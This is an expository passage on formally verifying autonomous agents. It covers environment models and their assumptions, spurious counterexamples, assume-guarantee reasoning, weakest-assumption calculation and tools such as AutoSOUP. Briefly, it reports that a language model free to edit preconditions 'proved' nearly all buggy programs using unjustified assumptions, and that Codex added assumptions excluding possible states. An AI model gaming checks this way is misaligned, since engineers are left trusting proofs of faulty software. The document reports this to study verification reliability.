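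Lahiri took 103 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one, for 206 programs in all. Each pair shared a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the function's result. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, translated the programs into C. It also wrote the preconditions from the function's description before it was given the postcondition. Lahiri's system then froze the preconditions so that the model could not adjust them to get a particular verdict. The bounded model checker CBMC searched for violations, following loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. If it found none, Lahiri counted the result as an abstention, since a violation might lie beyond that limit.

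CBMC produced 72 counterexamples, 65 for buggy programs and 7 for correct ones, so about 10% were false. It caught 63% of the buggy programs. Lahiri identifies preconditions as the main cause of the false counterexamples.

The proportion of spurious counterexamples would be higher in a collection with fewer bugs. Half of Lahiri's programs were buggy, and CBMC wrongly failed about 7% of the correct ones. If the same rates applied to 1,000 programs of which 100 were buggy, CBMC would produce about 63 real counterexamples and 61 spurious ones. Almost half the reports would then be spurious, even though the tool's error rates had not changed.

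Lahiri analysed individual errors in a second version of the system, which used the verification language Dafny and required a proof that a program violates its postcondition. This version refuted 53 programs, of which 6 were correct. All six failures can be reproduced in Python, on inputs that the descriptions never excluded:

| Purpose of the function | Input that causes the failure | Missing precondition |
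|---|---|---|
| Calculate 2ⁿ modulo p | p = −1 | p is positive |
| Convert a decimal number to binary | −3 | The number is not negative |
| Combine two strings of bits | Strings of different lengths | The lengths are equal |
| Count vowels | A capital I with a dot above it | The text is ASCII |
| Find the two closest numbers in a list | A "not a number" value | The list has no such values |
| Count letters separated by spaces | "a aa" | Each item is a single letter |

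Lahiri counted these as errors by the system because each description had at least one reading under which the postcondition was right. A developer whose users do enter negative numbers would consider the second failure a real bug. As with the rover's mast, the program and the input are not enough to classify the failure, and someone has to decide what the environment includes.

The Dafny version also proved five programs correct that the dataset labelled as buggy. In three cases, the precondition was too strong. Two of these functions had bugs that appeared only with fractional numbers, which the proofs didn't cover because the translation accepted only integers. In another case, Lahiri found that the label was wrong, because the program failed only on negative numbers, which its description ruled out.

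A comparison in the same paper shows the risk of choosing assumptions with the desired result in mind. Lahiri let a language model work with the verifier without separate stages or frozen preconditions, so the model could see the goal and change anything to reach it. It "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones, and 56% of the proofs contained an unjustified precondition. An engineer who writes an assumption after reading a counterexample can also see which assumption would make the failure go away.

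### What false negatives cost

A spurious counterexample takes time to diagnose, and the engineer has to repeat the check after each new assumption. The engineer may even redesign an agent that was already sound. Extra plans for impossible situations make the program larger and can make it behave worse in possible ones, as with the rover that stops taking photographs because of a stuck switch.

Engineers who are used to false alarms may dismiss a real counterexample and put the faulty agent into service, as they would after a false assurance. The unconstrained environment therefore protects against false assurance only if engineers act on the counterexamples it produces.

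Seshia and colleagues argue that this is a serious obstacle for AI-based systems. Over-approximate environments worked well in the traditional successes of formal verification, such as device drivers and the protocols that keep memory caches consistent, where the boundary between the system and its environment was well defined. A driverless car in rush-hour traffic has no such boundary, and it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter. Even with a complete list, the researchers expect an over-approximate model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

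They offer this as a judgement and give no measured rate. The cruise control agent is a partial counterexample. It satisfies P1 in an unconstrained environment because other components have already reduced the traffic to four percepts, and because P1 concerns only what the agent believes. Seshia and colleagues have in mind the requirement that a moving car keeps a minimum distance from every other object. If other vehicles can do anything, one of them can always drive into the car, so even a perfect driver would fail the check. To verify a requirement like this, engineers have to restrict what the other vehicles can do.

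## Writing assumptions about the world into the environment model

An engineer restricts what other vehicles, drivers or sensors can do by removing percept sets or sequences from the environment model. The simplest method is to edit the Java code that supplies the percepts, for example by making it skip every subset that contains the percepts for both pedals. With a dozen assumptions, however, a reader would have to work them out from the code. Ferrando and colleagues therefore designed a language for writing each assumption as a sentence close to ordinary English, and a compiler that turns the sentences into Java.

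### The assumption language

They named the language EAASL, for Environment Assumptions for Autonomous Systems Language. An engineer names the agent and lists the percepts it can receive and the actions it can perform. Up to this point, the specification describes an unconstrained environment. The engineer then adds constraints, which take three forms:

| Form | Example | Inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
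| When | when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe | Subsets with "driver_accelerates" but not "safe" |
| Before | car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit | Subsets with "at_speed_limit", until the driver has accelerated at least once |
| Cause | the action control_mast(open) causes curiosity to believe mast(open) | Subsets without "mast open", immediately after the rover orders its mast to open |

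A "when" constraint applies throughout the run, while a "before" constraint stops applying once the earlier event has happened. Engineers can also use the absence of a belief in either kind of constraint. For instance, they can exclude a driver who presses both pedals by writing that when the car believes the driver is accelerating, it does not believe the driver is braking. A "before" constraint can start with an action instead of a belief.

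These forms can exclude impossible combinations, impossible orders and actions that have no effect, all of which cause spurious counterexamples. EAASL has no form that excludes inputs that never arrive, so an engineer cannot use it to state that a rover's movement will eventually finish.

A readable assumption can still be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues explain their "before" example by saying that a car has to accelerate to reach the speed limit. But "driver_accelerates" refers to the driver's use of the pedal, and the cruise control agent can also accelerate on its own. A run in which the car reaches the limit without the driver's help, which is the normal use of cruise control, violates the assumption, so the constrained check leaves it out. EAASL could express the intended meaning more accurately by requiring the car to perform the action "accelerate" before it believes it is at the limit.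 Even that would exclude a car already at the limit when the driver switches the system on.

### Trace expressions

The compiler first translates the constraints into a trace expression, a formula that describes a set of event sequences. The events here are beliefs arriving, beliefs disappearing and the agent performing actions. The same expression can also generate a runtime monitor. In 2018, Ferrando and colleagues wrote trace expressions by hand, but people without a background in formal verification found them hard to use, which was one reason for creating EAASL.

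The cruise control example needs five operators:

| Expression | Sequences it describes |
|---|---|
| e : τ | Event e, followed by a sequence from τ |
| τ₁ ∨ τ₂ | A sequence from either τ₁ or τ₂ |
| τ₁ \| τ₂ | A sequence from τ₁ and one from τ₂, interleaved in any order |
| τ₁ ∧ τ₂ | A sequence that belongs to both τ₁ and τ₂ |
| ϑ ≫ τ | A sequence whose events of the types in ϑ follow τ, with no restriction on other events |

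In slightly simplified notation, the expression for an unconstrained "safe" percept is:

Safe = (bel(safe) : Safe) ∨ (not_bel(safe) : Safe)

Here bel(safe) is the event of the belief arriving, and not_bel(safe) is the event of it disappearing. Either can happen, after which the same expression applies again, so the sequence can continue forever. The compiler writes one expression like this for each percept and a similar one for each action, and interleaves them all. It then adds the constraints:

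Environment = (Beliefs | Actions) ∧ (ϑ₁ ≫ When) ∧ (ϑ₂ ≫ Before)

ϑ₁ contains the events that involve "safe" or "driver_accelerates", so the "when" constraint ignores the brake and the speed limit. The constraint itself works like a small machine with three states:

| Current beliefs | Event that the constraint forbids |
|---|---|
| Neither "safe" nor "driver_accelerates" | "driver_accelerates" arrives |
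| "safe" only | None |
| Both | "safe" disappears |

The last row shows that the assumption "the driver accelerates only when it is safe" restricts the other traffic as well as the driver. A careful driver may start to accelerate on a clear road just before another car cuts in. The trace expression excludes this sequence, because "safe" cannot disappear until the driver has stopped accelerating. In the generated Java environment, the two percepts can disappear in the same step, but "safe" still cannot disappear while the driver keeps accelerating.

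### From assumptions to permitted inputs

To generate the Java code, the compiler lists every set of percepts that satisfies the "when" constraints. The generated method draws from these sets instead of all the subsets. For a "before" constraint, the method records whether the earlier event has happened, and supplies sets containing the later percept only if it has. For a "cause" constraint, it supplies sets without the resulting percept only if the agent's last action was not the one that causes it.

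In 2018, Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe. The car has four percepts, so without these assumptions the environment model allows 16 subsets of them. Both pedals are present in 4 subsets, so the first assumption leaves 12. The driver accelerates without "safe" in 4 subsets, but the first assumption already removes the 2 that include the brake, so the second removes only 2 more, leaving 10.

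The formula that the 2018 paper gives for selecting these sets does not match this count. For each pair of events B₁ and B₂ that exclude each other, it requires of a permitted set S that:

B₁ ∈ S ↔ B₂ ∉ S

The double arrow means "if and only if". Applied to the pedals, the formula rules out a driver who presses both, but also one who presses neither. For the second assumption, B₁ is "driver_accelerates" and B₂ is the absence of "safe", so the driver must accelerate whenever it is safe. The table shows the difference. Each row represents two subsets, one with "at_speed_limit" and one without.

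| Accelerator | Brake | "safe" | Allowed by the two assumptions | Allowed by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The formula permits 4 subsets instead of 10. The second row contains the only inputs that let the agent accelerate on its own initiative. An environment built from the formula would never supply those inputs, so a check would not cover the main purpose of cruise control.

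The formula may be a misprint, since the paper's prose describes ordinary mutual exclusion, which gives 10 subsets. The state counts do not show whether it is. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) published generated environments in a data collection, *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, where readers can examine the code.

The 2021 paper uses a one-way implication instead:

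B₁ ∈ S ⟹ B₂ ∈ S

"Safe" must be present whenever the driver is accelerating, but the driver need not be accelerating whenever "safe" is present, which correctly expresses the "when" constraint. The 2021 specification does not exclude pressing both pedals, so it permits 12 subsets. Its "before" constraint limits these to the 6 without "at_speed_limit" until the driver first accelerates.

The code outline in the 2021 paper raises a different problem. If the method draws a set that a "before" or "cause" constraint forbids at that moment, it adds no percepts, so the agent receives the empty set. This is harmless for "before", because the later percept is absent. But it violates "cause", because the percept that the action is supposed to produce is absent too. After ordering its mast to open, the rover could still receive nothing. The paper omits low-level details, and the full compiler may handle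 this case. Ferrando and colleagues say they still hope to prove that the generated environments behave as the trace expressions specify. Until then, an engineer who relies on a constrained check should inspect the inputs the environment actually supplies, as well as their written description.

### How much computation the constraints save

Ferrando and colleagues measured the savings for P1, the cruise control agent's requirement about safety and braking. They published their first figures in an extended abstract, *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018), which has the same title as the data collection. Times are in minutes and seconds.

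| Experiment | Constraints | States without and with constraints | Time without and with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended abstract, 2018 | Never both pedals; driver accelerates only when safe | 949 → 355 | 18:55 → 4:45 |
| Full paper, 2018 | Same | 4,906 → 1,677 | 32:17 → 8:22 |
| 2021 paper | Driver accelerates only when safe; driver accelerates before the car reaches the limit | 7,378 → 2,947 | 12:07 → 4:33 |

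The constraints reduced the number of states by between 60% and 66% and the checking time by between 62% and 75%. In the 2021 paper, the constrained check needed about 40% of the states and 38% of the time that the unconstrained check needed, although the paper describes this as a reduction to one third. None of the papers tests the constraints separately, so the figures do not show how much each one contributed.

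In the full 2018 paper, the number of states fell by about two thirds, although the two assumptions remove only 6 of the 16 subsets. This is probably because removing an input also removes every state that the agent can reach only through that input. For example, if the driver never presses both pedals, the checker does not have to explore how the agent could later recover.

These savings were useful for measuring the method, but the constrained checks added no information about the agent, because P1 had already passed in the unconstrained environment and that proof also holds in every constrained one. When an unconstrained check can finish and the agent passes, the engineer has no reason to add constraints.

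The rover simulation is a better case for constraints, because the unconstrained check ran out of memory and crashed. The rover has eight percepts: one for a completed movement, three for the readiness of its wheels, mast and arm, and four for the mast and arm being open or closed. Ferrando and colleagues wrote nine constraints:

- The wheels, mast and arm must each report that they are ready before the rover receives "movement completed" (three "before" constraints).
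- The mast is never reported open and closed together, and neither is the arm (two "when" constraints).
- Ordering the mast or arm to open or close produces the corresponding percept (four "cause" constraints).

Eight percepts have 256 subsets. The constraints allow only three of the four combinations of mast percepts and three of the four combinations of arm percepts, which leaves 144 subsets. "Movement completed" is unavailable until all three parts have reported that they are ready, so only 72 subsets are possible before then. If the generated code enforces the constraint that an order to open the mast determines both mast percepts, the order leaves 48 of the 144 subsets for the next input. With all nine constraints, the check explored 10,438 states and finished in 51 seconds.

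AJPF reported that the rover met the requirement to move on from point a to point b with the mast and arm in the opposite positions, but the nine constraints do not seem strong enough to guarantee this. The rover leaves point a only after it receives "movement completed", and no constraint requires this percept to arrive. A run in which the rover waits at point a forever would satisfy the constraints but violate the requirement.

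The mast raises a similar problem. A "cause" constraint applies only to the input immediately after the action, so the mast could be reported closed right after the rover orders it to close, then reported open by the time the rover reaches point b. Engineers often forget to include the assumption that things stay as they are until something changes them. Something else in the generated environment or the checker may exclude these runs, but the paper does not explain what. The experiment therefore supports the claim that constraints can make a check fit in memory more strongly than the claim that the rover meets its requirement.

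The rover's printed trace expression also has an error that would be hard to spot in a long specification. One of the equations for the mast refers to "driver_accelerates" and "safe", which are percepts of the car.

### Assumptions inside the requirement

An engineer can also write an assumption into the requirement instead of the environment model, as Dennis and colleagues did for the satellite. If ψ is the assumption and φ is the original requirement, the engineer checks ψ → φ. The result is the same as removing the runs that violate ψ from the model and then checking φ.

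The opening condition of P1 is an assumption of this kind. Whether a run satisfies the part beginning with □◇ does not depend on how the run begins, so P1 is equivalent to:

◇B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking)

The left-hand side is the assumption that the car at some point believes it is safe. A reader therefore has to check both the requirement and the environment model to find out what a proof assumes.

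Where an assumption is written affects how much work the checker does and what the assumption can express. If it is in the requirement, the checker still has to generate inputs that violate it, whereas a constraint prevents the environment from supplying them. But temporal logic can express that something eventually happens, which constraints in EAASL cannot. The rover's engineers could have started their requirement with "if every movement eventually finishes".

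Further assumptions can enter when engineers translate an ordinary rule into logic. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, used AJPF to check an agent called the Executive, which makes the high-level decisions for an unmanned aircraft. One of the Rules of the Air requires two aircraft that approach each other head-on to turn right. Another requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and a third forbids flying so close to other aircraft as to create a danger of collision. The researchers translated all three into the same formula:

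□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

If the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it has switched to the emergency avoidance phase. The formula does not mention turning right, so the Executive could satisfy it even if another component steered the aircraft left. Webster and colleagues assume that the sensor detects every intruder, that the route planner produces a suitable route to the right, and that the flight control system follows it. They justify the translation by arguing that switching phase is all the Executive can do to avoid a collision. They state these assumptions in notes next to the formula, but a reader who saw only the formula and the result could easily conclude that they had proved much more.

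### Assumptions about measurements

EAASL constraints apply to percepts, which software produces from measurements. If that software is wrong, a constraint on its output can hide the mistake. Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, include the conversion in the model of the agent. The environment model then consists of assumptions about the raw measurements.

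One example is a drone that inspects pylons. It receives 11 kinds of input, including its altitude, its battery level and the distance to each inspection point. Small state machines convert these into 16 variables for the part of the program that chooses the drone's actions. One state machine uses two thresholds to classify the battery as "ok", "low" or "critical". The engineer makes assumptions about the battery level and checks the classification together with the decisions that depend on it.

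The same approach could apply to one version of the camera mast example, in which software converts a single angle reading into either "open" or "closed". An engineer could include the conversion in the check and prove that the two percepts never occur together, instead of assuming it. But the proof would be about a model of the software, because Dinh and Holvoet describe the agent in the language of the model checker NuXmv, whereas AJPF runs the agent's actual program.

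The measurements in their framework can change in any way that the assumptions do not exclude. NuXmv then checks that the assumptions together imply the required property. One assumption is that taking off increases the drone's altitude:

□(take_off → next(altitude) > altitude)

Another assumption is that the drone can change its location only when it is in the air and performing an action that involves movement. Some requirements need additional assumptions. To prove that the drone eventually visits every inspection point, Dinh and Holvoet also assume that the operator configures and starts the mission and never aborts it. Keeping such assumptions separate is useful because a proof that the drone lands only in the right place should not depend on the operator never aborting a mission.

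Their assumption that the drone is eventually no longer blocked shows how easily a formula can go wrong. In the paper it has this form, where "distance" is the distance to the next inspection point:

◇□(go_to_point ∧ point_index < 3 ∧ next(distance) < distance)

The variable point_index counts how many of the three points the drone has inspected. As printed, the assumption requires that from some moment on, the drone is always flying to a point, has always inspected fewer than three points, and is always getting closer to the next one. Since the count never goes down, the drone can never inspect all three points under this assumption. This contradicts the requirement that the assumption is supposed to support, which is that the drone eventually inspects all three.

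Dinh and Holvoet checked one version of the model with real numbers and another with a limited range of whole numbers. With whole numbers, no run can satisfy the printed assumption, because a distance cannot keep shrinking forever. An implication with an impossible condition is always true, so the requirement would pass vacuously, even for a drone that never took off.

Dinh and Holvoet probably meant that the distance decreases whenever the drone is flying to a point it has not inspected. This guarantees that a drone which keeps flying to the point will get there if distances are whole numbers, but not if they are real numbers, since the distance could then halve at every step and never reach zero. NuXmv might also miss such a run, because for models with unlimited ranges of numbers it searches for counterexamples of limited length, a method they acknowledge is incomplete. They report that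 all their properties passed in both versions, but they print only some of their assumptions, and the others may exclude this run.

### Modelling the physical surroundings

Webster and colleagues also built an explicit physical model, because some of the Rules of the Air involve quantities that are not in the Executive's ordinary inputs. One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. With the original environment model, which only supplies messages from sensors and other components, they could prove that the Executive responds to a warning about this limit, but not that the aircraft stays 500 feet away, because the model contains no distances.

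The new model keeps track of the speed, heading and position of the unmanned aircraft and one other aircraft, which approaches head-on. When the other aircraft comes within sensor range, the Executive orders an avoidance manoeuvre to the right, and it returns to its route once the danger has passed. The environment gives the Executive the belief "separationUnsafe" if and only if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. The requirement is that it never has this belief:

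□¬B separationUnsafe

The belief in this formula is always correct in the model, so the formula is a requirement about distance, though it is worded as one about belief. Webster and colleagues first checked a single run with a sensor range of 20,000 feet. They then let the range vary from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in steps of one metre. The Executive passed at all 1,001 values.

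To check the model's accuracy, the researchers compared it with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model, but within 820 feet in the simulator. The model let an aircraft change heading instantly, so it began to move out of the way sooner than a real aircraft could. This assumption was an unintended consequence of how the code updated the heading. The researchers measured the turning rate in the simulator, 0.83 degrees per second, and added it to the model. The minimum separation fell to 929 feet, and the Executive again passed at every sensor range.

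The corrected model still overestimated the separation by 109 feet, possibly because it did not include the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn. The error did not matter at a sensor range of 20,000 feet, because the simulator's 820 feet is still well above the limit. In a closer encounter, an error of that size could turn a violation into a pass. The result applies only to one intruder that flies straight towards the aircraft at a constant altitude and never reacts. An engineer could vary the intruder's speed, heading and starting point in the same way as the sensor range, but every addition increases the number of states to check.

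A more detailed model can therefore cover fewer of the agent's decisions. Webster and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports only whether an aircraft is approaching head-on. A checker that tries both values covers every input the sensor can give the agent. If the engineer replaces these two values with simulated aircraft that never approach head-on, the checker will never test how the agent responds to a head-on approach. For this reason, the researchers recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

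AJPF found one bug in the Executive with the simpler, message-based model, in under six minutes. The Executive failed to delete an old belief about its fuel level, so it could believe two different levels at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. The corrected program passed after about two hours. Simulated flights had missed the bug because the aircraft always carried enough fuel.

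## Deriving assumptions by analysis instead of by judgement

People who write assumptions by hand can exclude important behaviour without noticing, as with the speed-limit assumption that ruled out normal use of cruise control. Analysis tools can derive assumptions instead. Some start from the agent and calculate what it needs from its environment to meet a requirement. Others start from the code around a program and extract a model of what that code can do. A proof about the real system needs both kinds of information, because the environment may not provide what the agent needs.

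### A rule with two premises

Proofs that join these two parts use assume-guarantee reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the style as a fundamental pattern in specifications, in which a system assumes some properties and guarantees others in return. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. For an agent M and an environment N, the simplest rule has two premises:

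| Premise | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent premise | ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ | The agent meets the property under assumption A |
| Environment premise | ⟨true⟩ N ⟨A⟩ | The environment satisfies A, with nothing else assumed |

If both premises hold, the agent and the environment together have the property P.

An unconstrained environment corresponds to an assumption that excludes nothing, so the environment premise holds automatically. In the constrained checks of the cruise control agent, AJPF established only the agent premise. The engineers had only their own knowledge of driving to support the environment premise, that real drivers and roads satisfy the constraints (W ⊆ E).

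An assumption that is too weak makes the agent premise fail, while one that is too strong makes the environment premise fail. The weakest assumption excludes only what would break the property. It is the assumption A for which the following is true of every environment N:

N satisfies A if and only if M and N together satisfy P.

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002), in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, gave an algorithm that calculates the assumption an environment must satisfy for a component to have a required property. A model checker with an unconstrained environment reports a failure if even one environment could lead to a violation, which they consider too pessimistic. Their algorithm has three possible results: the property holds in every environment, it fails in every environment, or it holds in exactly those environments that satisfy the assumption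 the algorithm returns.

### Calculating a weakest assumption by hand

*Automated Compositional Verification* (Păsăreanu, 2012) works through an example with a three-state component. Its events are abstract, but they fit a robot that feeds parcels to a packing machine. The robot collects a parcel ("in"), hands it to the machine ("send") and waits for an acknowledgement ("ack") before it collects another. The machine releases parcels ("out"). The requirement is that "in" and "out" alternate, starting with "in", so that a second parcel never enters before the first has left. The machine cannot detect the robot collecting parcels, so an assumption about the machine can include only "send", "ack" and "out".

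The calculation begins by combining the robot's three states with the two possible states of the requirement, which depend on whether a parcel has entered and not yet left. This gives six situations:

| Situation | Parcel inside | Robot's next event | After that event | After "out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | "in" | 2 | Violation |
| 2 | Yes | "send" | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | Yes | "ack" | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | "in" | Violation | 1 |
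| 5 | No | "send" | 6 | Violation |
| 6 | No | "ack" | 1 | Violation |

In situation 4, the robot can collect another parcel, and the machine cannot stop it. Situation 4 therefore also counts as a violation, so the machine must not acknowledge a parcel in situation 3.

The calculation also has to allow for what the machine cannot see. At the start, the robot may still be in situation 1, or it may already have collected a parcel and moved to situation 2. Releasing a parcel would be acceptable in situation 2 but not in situation 1. The machine cannot tell which it is, so the assumption has to forbid "out" in both. Situation 5 then never arises, and three states are left:

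| Latest event | What the machine may do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| None, or "ack" | Wait for a parcel | "out" |
| "send" | "out" | "ack" |
| "out" | "ack" | "out" |

The weakest assumption is therefore that the machine releases each parcel before acknowledging it, and releases nothing else. This assumption doesn't restrict events the robot would never take part in, such as an acknowledgement when the robot has sent nothing.

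Suppose the real machine acknowledges each parcel on arrival and releases it later. This violates the assumption, and the robot can collect a second parcel too soon. If an engineer had instead assumed that the machine releases every parcel within one second, a machine that took two seconds would violate that assumption without causing harm. When the assumption is the weakest one, a failure of the environment premise always indicates a real fault. Otherwise, it may only mean that the assumption was too strong.

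A machine that accepts one parcel and then does nothing also satisfies the weakest assumption, because the robot waits forever and no second parcel enters. Giannakopoulou and colleagues warn that a component may have no useful behaviour left under its weakest assumption, which they treat as a sign that something is wrong with the component. Their algorithm handles only requirements that something bad never happens, so it cannot add the assumption that the machine eventually acknowledges the parcel.

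The researchers applied the algorithm to the software that carries out plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover. A developer suspected that one component could read a shared variable before another had finished with it, but could not produce a run in which this happened. The algorithm derived an assumption with 7 states from a model with 524. The assumption requires the other component to acquire a lock before reading the variable and keep it until it has cleared the variable. The design of that component satisfied the assumption. In another check, the algorithm derived a weaker rule about locks than the researchers had expected, because some of the behaviour their rule excluded could never occur with this component.

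The step of the calculation that deals with what the environment cannot observe takes exponential time in the worst case, although this did not happen on the rover. The calculation also needs a finite model of the component, whereas AJPF runs the agent's own code.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

A tool that has a detailed description of the environment does not need to calculate the weakest assumption. It can use counterexample-guided refinement, which is a loop:

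1. Start with an environment model that allows too much.
2. Check the agent against it. If the agent passes, the proof is complete.
3. If the agent fails, replay the counterexample on the detailed description of the environment.
4. If the environment can produce it, report a real fault and stop.
5. If not, refine the model enough to exclude the counterexample, and return to step 2.

In the version Păsăreanu describes, the tool builds the starting model by merging states of the environment. A correct packing machine has three states: idle, holding a parcel, and finished but not yet acknowledged. If the tool merges all three, the model allows any event at any time. The robot fails the check because this model can release a parcel before receiving one. The tool then replays that sequence on the real machine, which cannot perform it because it releases a parcel only when holding one. The tool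 therefore separates "holding" from the other two states, and the robot passes.

The resulting assumption has two states, one fewer than the weakest assumption. Merging states can add runs to the model but never removes any, so every version of the model contains every run of the real machine. The environment premise therefore holds for every version, and each refinement brings the agent premise closer to holding.

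The analysis depends on the replay. Suppose the machine acknowledges parcels too early, and the check returns the run "in", "send", "ack", "in". The replay shows that the machine can produce this run, so the tool reports a fault. Someone who only wanted the check to pass would skip the replay and add the assumption that the machine never acknowledges a parcel before releasing it. The robot would then pass, but the assumption is false, and the real robot and machine would still violate the requirement.

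For an agent in the physical world, there is usually no complete description on which to replay a counterexample. The loop can still generate assumptions, but a person has to decide whether they are true.

Excluding conditions until the proof succeeds can be legitimate if operators can enforce the exclusion. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and shrinks it until the system is provably safe and the assumptions about its vision fit the collected data. Researchers used it to find the lighting levels and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe. An airline can decide not to use the system outside those conditions, but a carmaker cannot decide what other drivers do.

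Other tools learn an assumption by using a model checker to test whether particular sequences of events are safe. Păsăreanu reports that this approach handled a Mars Exploration Rover resource manager with more than five users, whereas a check of the whole system ran out of memory. However, learning can take much longer than checking the whole system, and it does not always save memory.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

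When an agent sees its surroundings through a neural network, the network may be too large to verify, and nobody can model every image that the camera might take. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the camera and the network as part of the environment. It leaves the network's outputs unconstrained, calculates the weakest assumption about them, and then uses that assumption to test or monitor the network.

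The example is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of an airport taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer left, steer right or go straight. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

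In the simplest model, the aircraft can be left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and it can point left, straight or right. The network therefore has nine possible outputs. The researchers first assumed perfect estimates, and the system passed, which ruled out faults in the controller under ideal conditions. They then allowed any of the nine estimates at any time, whatever the aircraft's true position. The algorithm returned an assumption with seven states, one for each position the aircraft can safely reach:

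| True position and heading | Safe commands |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight or right |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight or left |
| Left of centre, straight | Straight or right |
| Left of centre, pointing left | Right |
| Right of centre, straight | Straight or left |
| Right of centre, pointing right | Left |

The network can be wrong without causing danger. If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the controller must steer left, and three of the nine estimates make it do so. One is correct, one gives the wrong position, and one gives the wrong heading. A weakest assumption permits all three, while requiring accurate estimates would exclude two of them.

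The system needs the network because it does not know its true position during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. This works because the aircraft in the model starts from a known position and each command has one fixed effect, so the sequence of estimates determines where the aircraft is. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could make the position inferred from the estimates wrong. In general, an assumption that can refer to fewer events has to exclude more behaviour, and sometimes no usable assumption is left.

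Finer divisions of the aircraft's position make the model much larger, but the assumption grows by only three states for each extra interval:

| Position intervals | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

These figures concern the agent premise. The researchers consider a formal proof of the environment premise infeasible, because it would have to cover the network, the camera and the conditions outside. Instead, they derive a simpler rule for each true position of the aircraft that lists the safe estimates. Developers can test a network against these rules using images taken from known positions. The project's industry partner uses the rules to help set requirements for the network.

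The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor, a program that checks the estimates and aborts the operation when they violate the assumption. To estimate how often this would happen, the researchers built a probabilistic model from TaxiNet's results on 11,108 images. According to the published error rates, the network was correct 96% of the time when the aircraft was in the centre, but when the aircraft was left of centre, it reported "centre" 68% of the time. With the monitor, the modelled aircraft never violated either safety requirement. However, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer for both versions of the network, though it rose more slowly for the more accurate one.

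The error rates also depend on the images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. Error rates measured on mostly bright images would therefore give a poor estimate of how often the monitor stops an aircraft at night. The assumption would not change, because it depends only on the controller and the aircraft.

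### Consulting the surrounding code

When the environment is software, a tool can check assumptions against it directly. AutoSOUP (Amusuo, Le Lievre et al., 2026) does this for components of C programs. A component's environment consists of the functions that call it and the functions it calls. The tool checks memory safety, meaning that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use.

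AutoSOUP starts with a permissive model, in which numbers from outside the component can take any value and pointers lead to valid memory with arbitrary contents. When the bounded model checker CBMC finds a violation, a language model proposes a precondition that would prevent it. AutoSOUP then looks for the places in the program where this value comes from, and a language model examines whether the code there respects the precondition. There are three possible outcomes:

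| Result of examining the surrounding code | AutoSOUP's response |
|---|---|
| The code always respects the precondition | Record it as an assumption |
| The code can break the precondition without causing the violation | Weaken the precondition and check again |
| The code can break the precondition and cause the violation | Report a memory error |

Amusuo and colleagues illustrate this with a function that writes records into a buffer that holds ten. Because of a bug, it writes one more record than the count it receives, so a count of 10 makes it write past the end. The precondition "the count is less than 10" suppresses the violation, and a tool that only added this precondition would declare the function safe. AutoSOUP also checks whether the function that supplies the count can return 10, and reports the bug if it can.

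The researchers evaluated AutoSOUP on 177 components from four embedded operating systems. These included 57 functions in which they had recreated 60 known vulnerabilities by reversing the fixes. AutoSOUP generated proofs for 93% of the 57 functions and for 75% of a random sample of other functions. It exposed 40 of the 60 vulnerabilities, while Codex, a general-purpose coding agent given the same goal but no procedure for choosing assumptions, exposed 17. Inaccurate environment models caused 14 of Codex's misses but only 2 of AutoSOUP's, and the researchers found that Codex often added assumptions that excluded possible states.

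On average, about 71% of the memory checks passed before AutoSOUP added preconditions, and about 99% passed afterwards. (The paper's text calls the 71% violations, but its table lists them as passed checks.) Preconditions could therefore remove most of the failures in the permissive model, so it matters whether the preconditions are true. AutoSOUP also reported possible violations beyond the 60, and the researchers confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities after reviewing some of these reports.

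Examining callers provides evidence for the environment premise but does not prove it. AutoSOUP can miss a caller that reaches the component indirectly, and the language model can be wrong about whether a caller satisfies a precondition. CBMC also checks loops only up to a limited number of repetitions.

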